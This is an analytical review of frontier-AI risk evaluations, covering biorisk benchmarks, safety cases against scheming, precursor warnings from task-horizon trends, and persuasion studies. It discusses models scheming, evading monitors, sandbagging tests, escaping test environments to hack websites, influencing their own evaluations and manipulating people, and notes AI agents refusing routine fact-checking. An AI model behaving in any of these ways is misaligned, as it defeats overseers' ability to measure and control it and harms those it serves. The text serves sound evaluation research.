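SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks evidence in four tiers, with theoretical arguments at the bottom, followed by tests of models on a computer, trials of people doing real laboratory work, and actual attacks or near misses. SecureBio builds computer tests, so it has an interest in defending them, but it lists many of their faults. Answers leak into training data, harmless questions are poor substitutes for dangerous work, and a company could train its model to do badly on a test while its real abilities kept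 growing. SecureBio also stresses that wrongly clearing a dangerous model does far more harm than wrongly flagging a safe one.

SecureBio's main argument for these tests is cost. It puts a benchmark at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars and a sufficiently large trial at millions. METR's figures are less clear-cut, with the laboratory trial at $1.9 million, against an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. A benchmark is cheap to run again on the next model, but that advantage shrinks if models beat it within months. Time may be the bigger difference, since companies launched four new frontier models during the eight weeks of the trial.

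A study's position in the hierarchy also doesn't guarantee its quality. SecureBio says a weekend experiment with ten friends is hardly better than an anecdote, and a badly designed trial can lead people to conclude there is no risk when the trial couldn't have detected one.

Its most useful proposal is to connect the tiers. Researchers would record where AI advice failed participants in a trial, build computer tests of those same failures, and check whether the test scores rise and fall with the uplift people get. They could then use the cheaper computer tests between trials. The SecureBio and RAND reanalysis of the cloning task is a first step. METR suggests running trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks, but only where a company can still tighten a model's safeguards after release, which excludes models whose files anyone can download.

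*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, a review by Turner (2026), is also mainly about how benchmark scores relate to real-world risk. He ran into the elicitation problem himself when he asked AI agents to check the paper's facts. Nearly every model he tried refused at some point because of the subject, and he finished the checking by hand.

### Making a proxy prove itself

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a formal requirement that evaluators show a proxy predicts results on other, similar tasks before they use it to draw conclusions about a dangerous one. They suggest that the proxy should explain more than a quarter of the variation in those results, in data not used to build the prediction.

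To decide which tasks are similar, experts would describe each one with 18 numbers for features such as complexity, time needed, specialist knowledge and how easily others could detect it. A worked example compares designing a protocol for a harmless protein with planning how to acquire sensitive biological materials. It gives a similarity of 0.78 and, from that, an 88% chance that the proxy is valid.

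Under the example's formula, two tasks with no similarity would still have a 68% chance of passing. Vaccaro and colleagues chose the example's values only as an illustration, and say that researchers would have to estimate them from data. The appendix also sets a lower standard than the main text. It asks for a correlation of 0.25 between uplift on the proxy and uplift on the target, which means that one explains only about 6% of the variation in the other.

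There is little data for fitting the formula. Of the nine public evaluations of harmful uplift that the paper lists, four gave no effect size, and the other five differed in their tasks and scoring. Fitting the formula would take many trials in which each person attempts both a proxy task and the real task it represents, and nobody can run such trials for the most dangerous tasks.

Evaluators would therefore still have to extrapolate from safe tasks to a dangerous one, so the requirement is more useful for rejecting proxies than for approving them. If multiple-choice questions about cloning can't predict how well novices choose pieces of DNA in a harmless experiment, evaluators have no good reason to trust them to predict performance in a harmful one.

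## Which abilities matter in many threat models at once?

An enabling capability is a general ability, such as carrying out long tasks alone, that many threat models depend on. Evaluators can therefore test for it without first choosing a threat scenario. Most enabling capabilities are also useful in ordinary work, so evaluators can often measure them directly with harmless tasks.

| Enabling capability | Misuse by people | Harm by an AI system acting alone |
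|---|---|---|
| Carrying out long tasks alone | Network attacks, scams run on thousands of victims | Sabotage, escape from the developer's computers |
| Using tools | Network attacks, biological design | Nearly every pathway |
| Finding and fixing its own errors | Network attacks, weapons planning | Any plan with many steps |
| Persuading people | Phishing, fraud | Talking staff into relaxing their oversight |
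| Acting unnoticed | Intrusions, moving stolen money | Evading or disabling monitors |
| Recognising a test | Little direct use | Behaving well only when evaluators are watching |
| Doing AI research | Improving a stolen model | AI development that outruns safety testing |

Recognising a test matters for an extra reason, because a model that can do it may distort its scores on everything else.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* uses the term more broadly, for any ability essential to a threat scenario. Its examples include narrow skills, such as doctoral knowledge relevant to one biological agent, but some of its examples appear in more than one scenario. "Monitor awareness", a model's ability to work out whether and how people are monitoring it, appears both in a scenario where the model disables its monitors and in one where it evades them.

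### One test for many threat models

Suppose evaluators have 20 scenarios in which a model must work unaided for ten hours, and the longest task it can reliably finish takes a person one hour. A single test is then evidence against all 20 scenarios, and against any identified later that also require ten hours of unaided work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' safety policies, and most got close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. A general test doesn't identify unknown risks, but a low score limits what they could involve.

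A low score on an ability is stronger evidence against a threat when the harm requires that ability than when the ability only helps. A model that can't work for long on its own can still harm people through one bad action, or with help from a person who steps in every hour. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) made this distinction for Claude Opus 4, arguing that the company's general evidence gave strong reassurance about pathways that need long, reliable work without detection, and less about other pathways.

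A high score proves even less, because evaluators usually measure long tasks on software, where mistakes show up quickly, and the results are a poor guide to slow laboratory work. Even one company's ratings of one model can differ by type of harm. In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 evaluation report* (2026) rated the model's risk of escaping human control "moderate or lower". Meta could not rule out that the same model, before safeguards, posed "high" risk in cybersecurity or in chemical and biological weapons.

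The other objection is that a mistake in a general test spreads to every conclusion that relies on it. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers, and that the risk from the model automating any kind of research was therefore very low. Opus 4.6 had already beaten most of the autonomy tests. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the finding about entry-level jobs rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. If they misjudged the model, perhaps because they hadn't learned to use it well, the company's conclusion was unsupported for every field of research.

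The shortage of good general tests has since got worse. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's August report on Model 2, an internal model slightly more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements. It still has a measure of how well a model can substitute for its researchers, on which Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%, according to Mowshowitz.

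### Google DeepMind's argument from missing abilities

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Google argued that a model needs both basic situational awareness and top human-level stealth to cause severe harm by scheming, so a model that lacks either can't cause it. Google later repeated this argument for Gemini 3 Pro. The argument doesn't require showing that the model's goals are good, which is much harder. Google set the stealth requirement so high because ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, and it reasoned that a model under comparable oversight would have to be as skilled as those employees.

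Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, tested the premise that a model needs both by looking for pathways to severe harm that need neither. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the whole review for three months. They describe three scenarios in which an employee's mistake opens the way:

| Scenario | What happens | Abilities the model must have |
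|---|---|---|
| Badly isolated test | A researcher gives the model powerful credentials and open internet access, and it sets itself up outside the company | Hacking, long-term planning |
| Coding assistant | A reviewer approves a plausible change that later brings down cloud services | Writing code |
| Flaw-finding tool | An engineer rushes out the model's patch, which contains a new flaw that outsiders exploit | Hacking, writing code |

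Situational awareness and stealth would help in all three scenarios but aren't necessary. The reviewers thought each one moderately plausible unless the company added further defences. Three months later, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an incident uncomfortably close to the first scenario.

The reviewers also cite two accidents. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Nobody had to hide anything, because ordinary controls let a bad change through. (Knight Capital's loss falls short of the $1 billion that the reviewers themselves set as the financial threshold for severe harm, so CrowdStrike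 is the better example.)

Accidents refute the headline claim of Google's safety case, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", because that wording covers a misaligned model that makes no attempt to hide. The body of the paper mostly discusses scheming, and a defender of Google could fairly point out that accidents don't refute that narrower argument.

A stronger objection to the narrower argument is that Google mainly tested the model by itself, while a model at work has instructions, memory, tools and permissions that can supply some of what it lacks. For example, its instructions may tell it where it is running. A series of harmless-looking actions can add up to a harmful one without any single step alerting a monitor. A model may also write more code than people can check, so it can plant weaknesses without much skill at hiding them. If so, a schemer may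 need much less stealth than the best humans are capable of, and failing a test that requires that level wouldn't show that the model is safe.

The reviewers also object to treating one missing ability as enough. A model that understands its situation but can't hide might persuade employees to reduce their oversight. One that can hide but doesn't understand its situation might find the information it needs in its instructions. They recommend that Google show both abilities are missing.

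### How much the tests could show

Nine of Google's 11 tests of situational awareness are variations on one task, changing a restrictive setting. The reviewers count about three distinct tests in the set. Suppose a model with situational awareness still has a 30% chance of failing any one test, because it gives up early or mishandles a tool. If the tests were unrelated, it would fail all 11 about twice in a million tries, but it would fail all three almost 3% of the time.

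The reviewers judged that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported Google's claim. Another tested whether a model could steer people towards a bad decision, which models did undetected 35% to 56% of the time. The reviewers thought this test measured persuasion more than stealth. Tests of general abilities often have this problem, because a task seldom depends on only one of them.

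They concluded that the results were moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on these tasks and weak evidence that it lacks the underlying abilities in real use. That seems right, though they judged Google by the standard for a deployment decision and could not establish whether the company had used the safety case to make one. Their findings don't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

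The argument is also short-lived. Google expected it to cover immediate successors for about four months. Meanwhile, AI developers are trying to build many of the abilities whose absence it relies on, since a model that understands its own setup, for example, is a better assistant.

### Several claims that rest on one

Claim 1 in the misalignment case of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain them. The evidence is that the models do badly in tests of reasoning without a visible trace, keeping plans out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and misbehaving selectively. Anthropic had assessed some of these abilities separately in April, in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview.

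Several later claims depend on Claim 1. Anthropic has seen no severe, widespread misalignment in its earlier models and infers that its new ones probably have none either, but this follows only if Anthropic would have noticed such misalignment. Anthropic also expects to catch a model that tries to do harm, because the model would have to try repeatedly and some of its attempts would be monitored. This argument also fails if the model can hide its attempts from the monitors.

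An invented example shows how these claims can fail together. Suppose that, before any evidence, there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned. Evaluators look for signs of misalignment and find none. The columns differ only in how often oversight would notice a misaligned model, in testing and later in use.

| | Oversight notices 95% of the time | Oversight notices 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
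| Chance that the model is misaligned, given no signs | 0.55% | 9.1% |
| Chance that nobody stops the harm | 5% | 90% |
| Chance of misalignment and unstopped harm | 0.03% | 8.2% |

The risk is about 300 times as large in the second column because the same mistake raises both of the numbers that Anthropic would multiply. Even if the second column had only a 5% chance of being the true one, it would account for over 90% of the total risk. Multiplying the two numbers as though they were independent would miss this.

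Anthropic admits that many of its other claims depend on Claim 1 and that it worries about being wrong on it. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but puts little weight on the evidence, since a model that is good at hiding could also hide that skill in a test. Anthropic has since described Claude Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its extended thinking and at completing covert side tasks. This is a reason not to assume the claim holds for models newer than those in the August report, though it doesn't make the claim false.

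Claim 1 could also be true but insufficient, because oversight can miss things that nobody is hiding. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times in one evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old records.

Some of the August argument would still hold without Claim 1. For example, part of the case against deliberately planted misalignment is that few people would have a motive to plant it, which doesn't depend on how well a model hides. Anthropic could make it easier to judge how much its risk rating depends on Claim 1 by publishing the rating both with and without it.

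### All the abilities or any of them

Under its February 2025 framework (Meta, 2025), Meta used to start by testing whether a model had all of a scenario's enabling capabilities and performed well enough on them. It then tested only the models that passed, to see whether they could "uniquely enable" the scenario.

This is the same reasoning as Google's, and it is sound if every ability on the list is essential and every test is accurate. Suppose a model has all three abilities that a scenario needs, and each test has a one in five chance of missing an ability the model has. Under this rule, the model would go on to further testing only 51% of the time. If passing any one test were enough, it would go on 99% of the time.

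The current version, dated 7 April 2026, no longer contains the rule, although its change log doesn't mention the removal. For loss of control, a model that meets any one checkpoint now goes on to harder tests. The checkpoints include reliably completing software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more, deliberately changing its performance in an evaluation designed to elicit that, and carrying out a side task that conflicts with its main task without doing the main one much worse. In cybersecurity, a model moves on if it solves at least 75% of the simple challenges in any one category within ten attempts, and Meta provisionally rates it "high" until it finishes the harder tests.

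The new rule catches more of the dangerous models but also sends more harmless ones for expensive testing. The two-hour checkpoint probably now distinguishes little between frontier models, since Mythos Preview was already solving cyber tasks that take experts eight hours.

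## Can a test give warning before a dangerous ability arrives?

A checkpoint like Meta's two-hour software task is useful only if models reach it well before they become dangerous. Safeguards take months to build, so a company that waits until a model proves dangerous to start building them will finish too late. Evaluators therefore look for precursor tasks, which a model should master some time before it gains the dangerous ability.

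Designers choose a precursor by working backward from the hard step in a threat model, for example by making that step easier. If the threat is a model that takes over a hardened company network, the precursor can be a similar attack on a network with no defences. Claude Mythos Preview was finishing AISI's undefended range, The Last Ones, before GPT-6 Astra solved the hardened range, Zero Energy.

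Another way to get warning is to test for an ability that the dangerous one requires. For example, a model can't plan to evade its monitors until it can work out that somebody might be monitoring it. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) calls these precursory capabilities and compares them to a burglar's ability to hold the tools, which the burglar needs before picking the lock of a vault.

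Designers can also track a general ability that tends to grow alongside the dangerous one. Anthropic used performance on short AI research tasks as an early sign that a model might replace a researcher. General abilities are usually the easiest to measure, but they don't necessarily appear before the dangerous ability.

All of these methods assume that the precursor arrives long enough before the danger for someone to act. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out this assumption and several others. The precursor has to be necessary for the danger, the test has to bring out the model's full ability, and evaluators have to test often enough. They point out that nobody has a method for predicting how long the gap between precursor and danger will be, or whether there will be one. Even a necessary precursor doesn't guarantee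 a gap, since a model could learn that it has monitors and how to evade them in the same training run.

### How long the warning lasts

If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling at a steady rate, the warning time is:

warning time = doubling time × log₂(length at which danger begins ÷ length of the precursor)

Suppose the precursor task takes a human expert 4 hours and the danger begins when models can do 64-hour tasks. The length of task models can do must double four times to reach that point (8, 16, 32 and 64 hours). At four months per doubling, the warning lasts 16 months, and a company that needs a year to build safeguards finishes with four months to spare. At two months per doubling, the warning lasts 8 months and the safeguards are four months late.

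The best-known doubling times come from METR, which measures a model's time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that the model would complete half the time. METR (2026) published three estimates in January, depending on which years it counts:

| Trend | Doubling time | Warning, 4 to 64 hours | Left after a year of building safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 784 days | 419 days |
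| Since 2023 | 131 days | 524 days | 159 days |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 356 days | 9 days late |

Even the last row holds only if progress doesn't speed up further. If the first doubling took 89 days and each later one took 15% less time than the one before, the warning would last about 284 days.

The doubling time seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons of individual models are much less certain. If the people who timed the tasks were unusually fast or slow, a horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would change the warning time by 107 days on the fastest trend.

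The uncertainty is greater for the strongest models. In January, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) acknowledges in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. If horizons doubled every 89 days, the central estimate would put Opus 4.6 about 215 days from the 64-hour danger level in the example. The low end would put it 320 days away, and the high end would mean it had already reached that level.

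METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Two of the four doublings in the example are above 16 hours, so evaluators would have no reliable measurement for roughly the last six months of the warning. The January task set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them.

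A single precursor task also gives unreliable warning. GPT-5 had a time horizon of a little over two hours, but among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. An evaluator who relied on one task from either group would have got the warning far too early or too late, so a precursor test needs a set of tasks.

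Some doublings of task length also add more difficulty than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI models. A 3-minute precursor would therefore give little warning of a danger at 30 minutes, even though more than three doublings separate them. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling, so this problem doesn't affect the example from 4 to 64 hours.

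Some critics think these trends make dangerous abilities look closer than they are. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 15 months on the fastest trend. His point matters most for dangers that involve long, messy projects, such as running a research programme, and less for breaking into a network, where a model finds out quickly whether each step worked, as it does in METR's tasks.

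### How the early warnings ran out

Once models master a precursor test, evaluators need a harder one to tell how close the models are to the dangerous ability. The Frontier Model Forum's standard advice is to write harder variants or find new tasks, but models have been mastering tests faster than evaluators replace them. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's cyber tests.

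Opus 4.6 also scored too high for the AI research tests to rule out danger. Anthropic's danger level was a model that could replace its entry-level researchers. Nobody could test that directly, so Anthropic set thresholds on shorter tasks and would rule the ability out if a model scored below them. On one in-house set of AI research tasks, the threshold was 0.6 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613.

Barely exceeding a rule-out score doesn't show that a model is dangerous. The test had arguably worked as a precursor, since the model passed it while still unable to replace a researcher. But no harder test was ready to show how much time was left, so Anthropic relied on staff impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and on the survey of 16 employees.

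Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought Opus 4.6 could fully automate such a job, even with the better tools expected soon. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed with this conclusion but disputed that the survey could support it. The review reports that five people at first gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model, though one never directly answered the question. The lowest option on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the result would have been the same if all 16 had privately put the chance at 40%. The question also covered only the next three months, a quarter of the time that the safeguards in the example need.

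New tests have not caught up since. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in a METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these abilities were also getting harder to measure.

Anthropic's later reports rely more on the pace of its own progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company's July 2026 policy sets the threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, if AI is plausibly the cause. In August, SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic did not think it had reached that point. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, in late September. In a later card the figure was about 1.7, and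 counting unreleased models raises it to about 1.9.

In early November, METR estimated from internal data that progress was about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic wrote in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who didn't work on METR's assessment, thinks it already has. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't resolve the doubt left by METR's range.

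Measuring the pace of progress avoids having to decide whether short tasks are a good stand-in for research. But a company can see that its pace has doubled only afterward, so the measure gives little warning of the acceleration. Anthropic went from "not met" to roughly at the threshold in under three months. The measure could still give warning of something worse, such as AI systems that improve themselves without people. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts that less than a year away, which would again be too soon for safeguards that take a year.

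### When the danger comes first

The dangerous ability can arrive before its supposed precursor. GPT-6 Astra was poor at evasion but still took over the unmonitored Zero Energy network, so a test that treated evasion as the precursor of such an attack would have given no warning. Similarly, Opus 4.6 showed signs of cyber abilities that Anthropic had expected only later.

The precursor and the danger can also arrive together if both depend on the same improvement. In the earlier ten-step example, the ability to notice and fix errors raised a model's success on the whole pathway from 35% to 90%. On a test of a single step, its score would rise only from 90% to 99%.

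New tools can have the same effect without a new model. An experimental scaffold (or harness) more than doubled the performance of Opus 4.6 on one of Anthropic's automated tests. Some of the surveyed staff thought a powerful enough scaffold would already bring the model up to the danger level. On the fastest trend, a new scaffold that doubled the length of task a model could complete would remove 89 days of warning at once. Such a scaffold could also appear months after the model's release, when evaluators have moved on to the next one.

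A model might also fail a precursor test on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart think developers can't currently justify assuming they have brought out everything a model could do on its own. If a model hid its ability from the 4-hour mark until it reached 16 hours, half of the warning in the example would be lost. Pistillo and Stix took the idea of precursors from event trees in nuclear safety, where equipment such as pumps can't fail an inspection on purpose.

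A related problem is that Anthropic's testers increasingly use the models to run the tests. Under time pressure, they used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that evaluated it and to analyse the results. Anthropic doesn't believe this posed a significant risk with Opus 4.6, but acknowledges that a misaligned model could influence the system that measures it.

### Setting the alarm earlier

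The obvious remedy is a safety margin. On the 89-day trend, the horizon doubles 4.1 times during a year of work on safeguards, so the alarm in the example should sound at about 3.7 hours instead of 4. If evaluators also test a new model only every 90 days, and the measured horizon could be too low by a factor of 2.3, the alarm would have to sound at about 48 minutes.

METR puts the horizon of Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in early 2025, at 60 minutes. Under this rule, a company would have had to start building safeguards then, and a year later Opus 4.6 would probably still have been well short of the dangerous ability. The margin is meant to give early warning, but a company under commercial pressure will be tempted to call it a false alarm. The alarm couldn't go off much earlier either, since Fithian's results suggest that tasks under 30 minutes barely distinguish one model from another.

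Some remedies take fewer resources. Anthropic tests several versions of a model during training and counts the best score any of them achieves, which makes it less likely that testers will miss an ability because one version performed poorly. METR recommends that Anthropic also track leading indicators such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on the inputs to AI research, which remain useful after models can complete every task in a fixed set.

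Pistillo and Stix propose dividing the path to each dangerous ability into zones, using scheming as their example. In the earliest zone, the model can reason about itself and achieve goals. Later it can reason that being discovered would hurt its chances of success, then it can lie about its abilities, and finally it can do so under strong oversight. A test of whether a model is lying about its abilities is least reliable in the last zones, so evaluators would have to rely on warnings from the earlier ones.

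Pistillo and Stix want developers to tell a government AI safety institute as soon as internal tests find a precursor, before release. They point to nuclear plants, whose owners must state a maximum power level when they apply for a licence. Early disclosure would give officials the full warning time instead of whatever is left at launch. But Pistillo and Stix present their zones only as an illustration, and nobody knows whether a model takes two months or two years to go from one to the next. The first zone no longer gives any warning, since any useful assistant can achieve goals.

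Barnett and Thiergart go further and want regulators to make developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests, have outside experts review them, and halt development if the justification is inadequate. They also think nobody can yet justify assuming a wide enough gap, so a regulator who applied their rule strictly would have to stop frontier development now. A less strict regulator could still require each company to publish the doubling time it assumes and how long its safeguards would take to build.

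## How can harms without a single hard step be tested?

Designers find a precursor by working backward from a hard step, but some harms have no hard step. These diffuse harms build up from many small effects across many people. Political manipulation can tilt an election through thousands of conversations that each matter little. Emotional dependence can grow as lonely people spend more evenings with a chatbot and fewer with friends. Easily made fakes can make people doubt genuine photographs too, so that they lose trust in information generally. People can also lose control of institutions gradually, as one office after another lets an AI system make its decisions, until the staff could no longer do the work without it.

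The bottleneck method needs an attacker, a sequence of steps and an outcome that either happens or doesn't. In the last three examples there may be no attacker. The user is the person harmed, and the company is selling something the user likes. A propaganda campaign does have an attacker, but it has no step at which it fails outright, since a campaign that persuades half as many people as intended still does half the harm. A designer who looks for the hard step will find only ordinary skills that every current model has, such as writing a friendly message.

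### Counting people instead of steps

For diffuse harms, designers can replace the chain of steps with a different product:

total effect = people exposed × effect per person × how long it lasts

Suppose an assistant has 10 million users and shifts the share who hold some political view by half a percentage point. No individual user would notice anything odd, but 50,000 people would have changed their minds, enough to decide a close election. If the change lasted six months, it would add up to 25,000 person-years of changed opinion.

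A trial would probably miss it too. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly this many people in each arm:

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the share of people who hold the view without the AI, and d is the change the researchers want to detect. If p is 50% and d is half a percentage point (0.005), n is 160,000. The table compares this assistant with an invented chatbot that is far more manipulative but has few users.

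| | Popular assistant | Manipulative chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 10 million | 100,000 |
| Effect per person | 0.5 points | 10 points |
| Minds changed | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Participants needed in each arm | 160,000 | 400 |

A modest trial would detect the chatbot's harm but miss the assistant's, which is five times as large. Researchers can reduce the number of participants needed by asking people for their views beforehand. If these earlier answers explain 80% of the variation in the later ones, the trial needs about a fifth as many people, but that is still 32,000 in each arm.

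Feedback can make the total larger than the product. If each person whose mind changes then changes 0.2 other minds on average, and those people do the same, the 50,000 becomes 62,500. At 0.5 it becomes 100,000. Feedback can also shrink the total, for example if the other side runs its own campaign or people grow wary of chatbots. A trial that keeps its participants apart can't measure either effect.

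The formula fits institutions less well. The natural unit is the decision rather than the person, and the most important factor may be a feedback loop in which staff who stop making decisions lose the skill and then have to delegate more. Nobody can measure this by randomly assigning half of a country's tax offices to depend on AI for ten years.

### What the persuasion experiments found

The best evidence is on political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had models argue for a set position on a British political issue, then compared participants' opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points (41%) further than a static message written by AI. For GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points (52%).

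These figures imply that a conversation moved opinion by about 10 points in total and a static message by about 7. A campaign that could already write messages that good would therefore get an uplift of about 3 points from the chatbot.

The researchers contacted the GPT-4o participants again a month later and found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained. One follow-up isn't enough to tell how much of it lasts longer. If the effect keeps shrinking to 40% of its previous size each month, a 10-point shift falls to 0.04 points after six months. If whatever survives the first month is permanent, 4 points remain.

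Persuading people to act seems to work differently from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), participants talked to an AI model about either a real petition or a neutral subject. Those who discussed the petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it, but the models' effects on opinion and on signing were uncorrelated. People who said they had learned something from the conversation changed their opinions more, but learning was only weakly related to whether they signed. Measuring only opinions would therefore have been a poor way to predict which conversations led people to sign.

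Google DeepMind ran the broadest set of experiments, testing Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine studies that covered public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). The paper defines manipulation as persuasion that works by getting around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting fear or misrepresenting facts.

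Participants in the finance studies divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and those in the health studies chose between two invented food supplements. About a third read cards with one-sided arguments. Another third talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques. The rest talked to a model that had the hidden goal but no such instructions, and was told not to deceive. Afterwards participants could act on their choice, for instance by giving up part of their bonus.

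In the policy conversations, the model used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate and in 8.8% when given only the goal. The two versions changed policy views about equally often, and both did better than the cards. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, and disparaging other groups with more. These correlations may partly reflect which participants provoked which replies. Still, the results agree with Google's comparison of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, where counting manipulative techniques was also a poor guide to how well a model persuaded.

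Results also didn't carry over from one topic to another. The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, where the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

Even this large programme could detect only fairly large effects. It had about 1,120 people per arm for each subject. By the formula above, that is enough to detect a change of about 6 points from a 50% baseline, which is twelve times the shift in the example.

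### From a paid study to real life

In some ways these experiments overstate what would happen outside the study. Researchers paid people to take part, and Google's participants had to exchange at least five messages with the model. They also couldn't leave the browser window, so that they wouldn't discover that the charities in the study didn't exist. Voters, by contrast, can look things up, hear the other side or close the chat.

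Getting people to start the conversation is probably the largest obstacle. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* warns that this kind of engagement may be hard to scale outside a paid survey. If all 10 million people in a campaign's audience had the petition conversation, a 12.8-point effect would produce 1.28 million extra signatures. If only 1% of them did, it would produce 12,800, fewer than the 50,000 from a leaflet that moved the whole audience by half a point. CSIS similarly argues that AI can produce propaganda in bulk, but that the propaganda still needs an audience and a place on the platforms people use.

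But a popular AI assistant already has users who come back every day, often with questions about money, health or loneliness, and some have used it for years. Testing a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot may understate what such an assistant could do. Akbulut and colleagues say that companionship, romance and mental health are among the settings they did not study, as are voice and video. They studied only conversations between one model and one person, so they did not test the use of models to write material for influence campaigns.

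### OpenAI's and Google's rules

OpenAI and Google made opposite decisions on whether to track persuasion, about five months apart. OpenAI's first framework for severe risks, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published in April, removed it. The company wrote that persuasion did not meet its criteria for tracking and that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It said it would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse. It also supported state laws on content provenance, meaning records of where media came from.

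OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Severe means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The last criterion rules out most diffuse harms, however large the total, because they arrive slowly and could be reversed. Elections are harder to classify because voters feel the result at once and usually can't undo it for years.

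Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or folding it into its existing policies, instead of treating it as a core risk. That is a fair reading, since OpenAI also left persuasion out of the 2025 framework's second tier, the "research categories" for risks that don't yet qualify for the first.

OpenAI has since returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, which lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. The other three each have three severity tiers, but manipulation has none, and OpenAI describes its approach to it as exploratory. It believes that monitoring after release may suit manipulation risks better than model evaluations beforehand. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework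 again, but the changes described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) concern monitoring, alignment and security, with no mention of persuasion.

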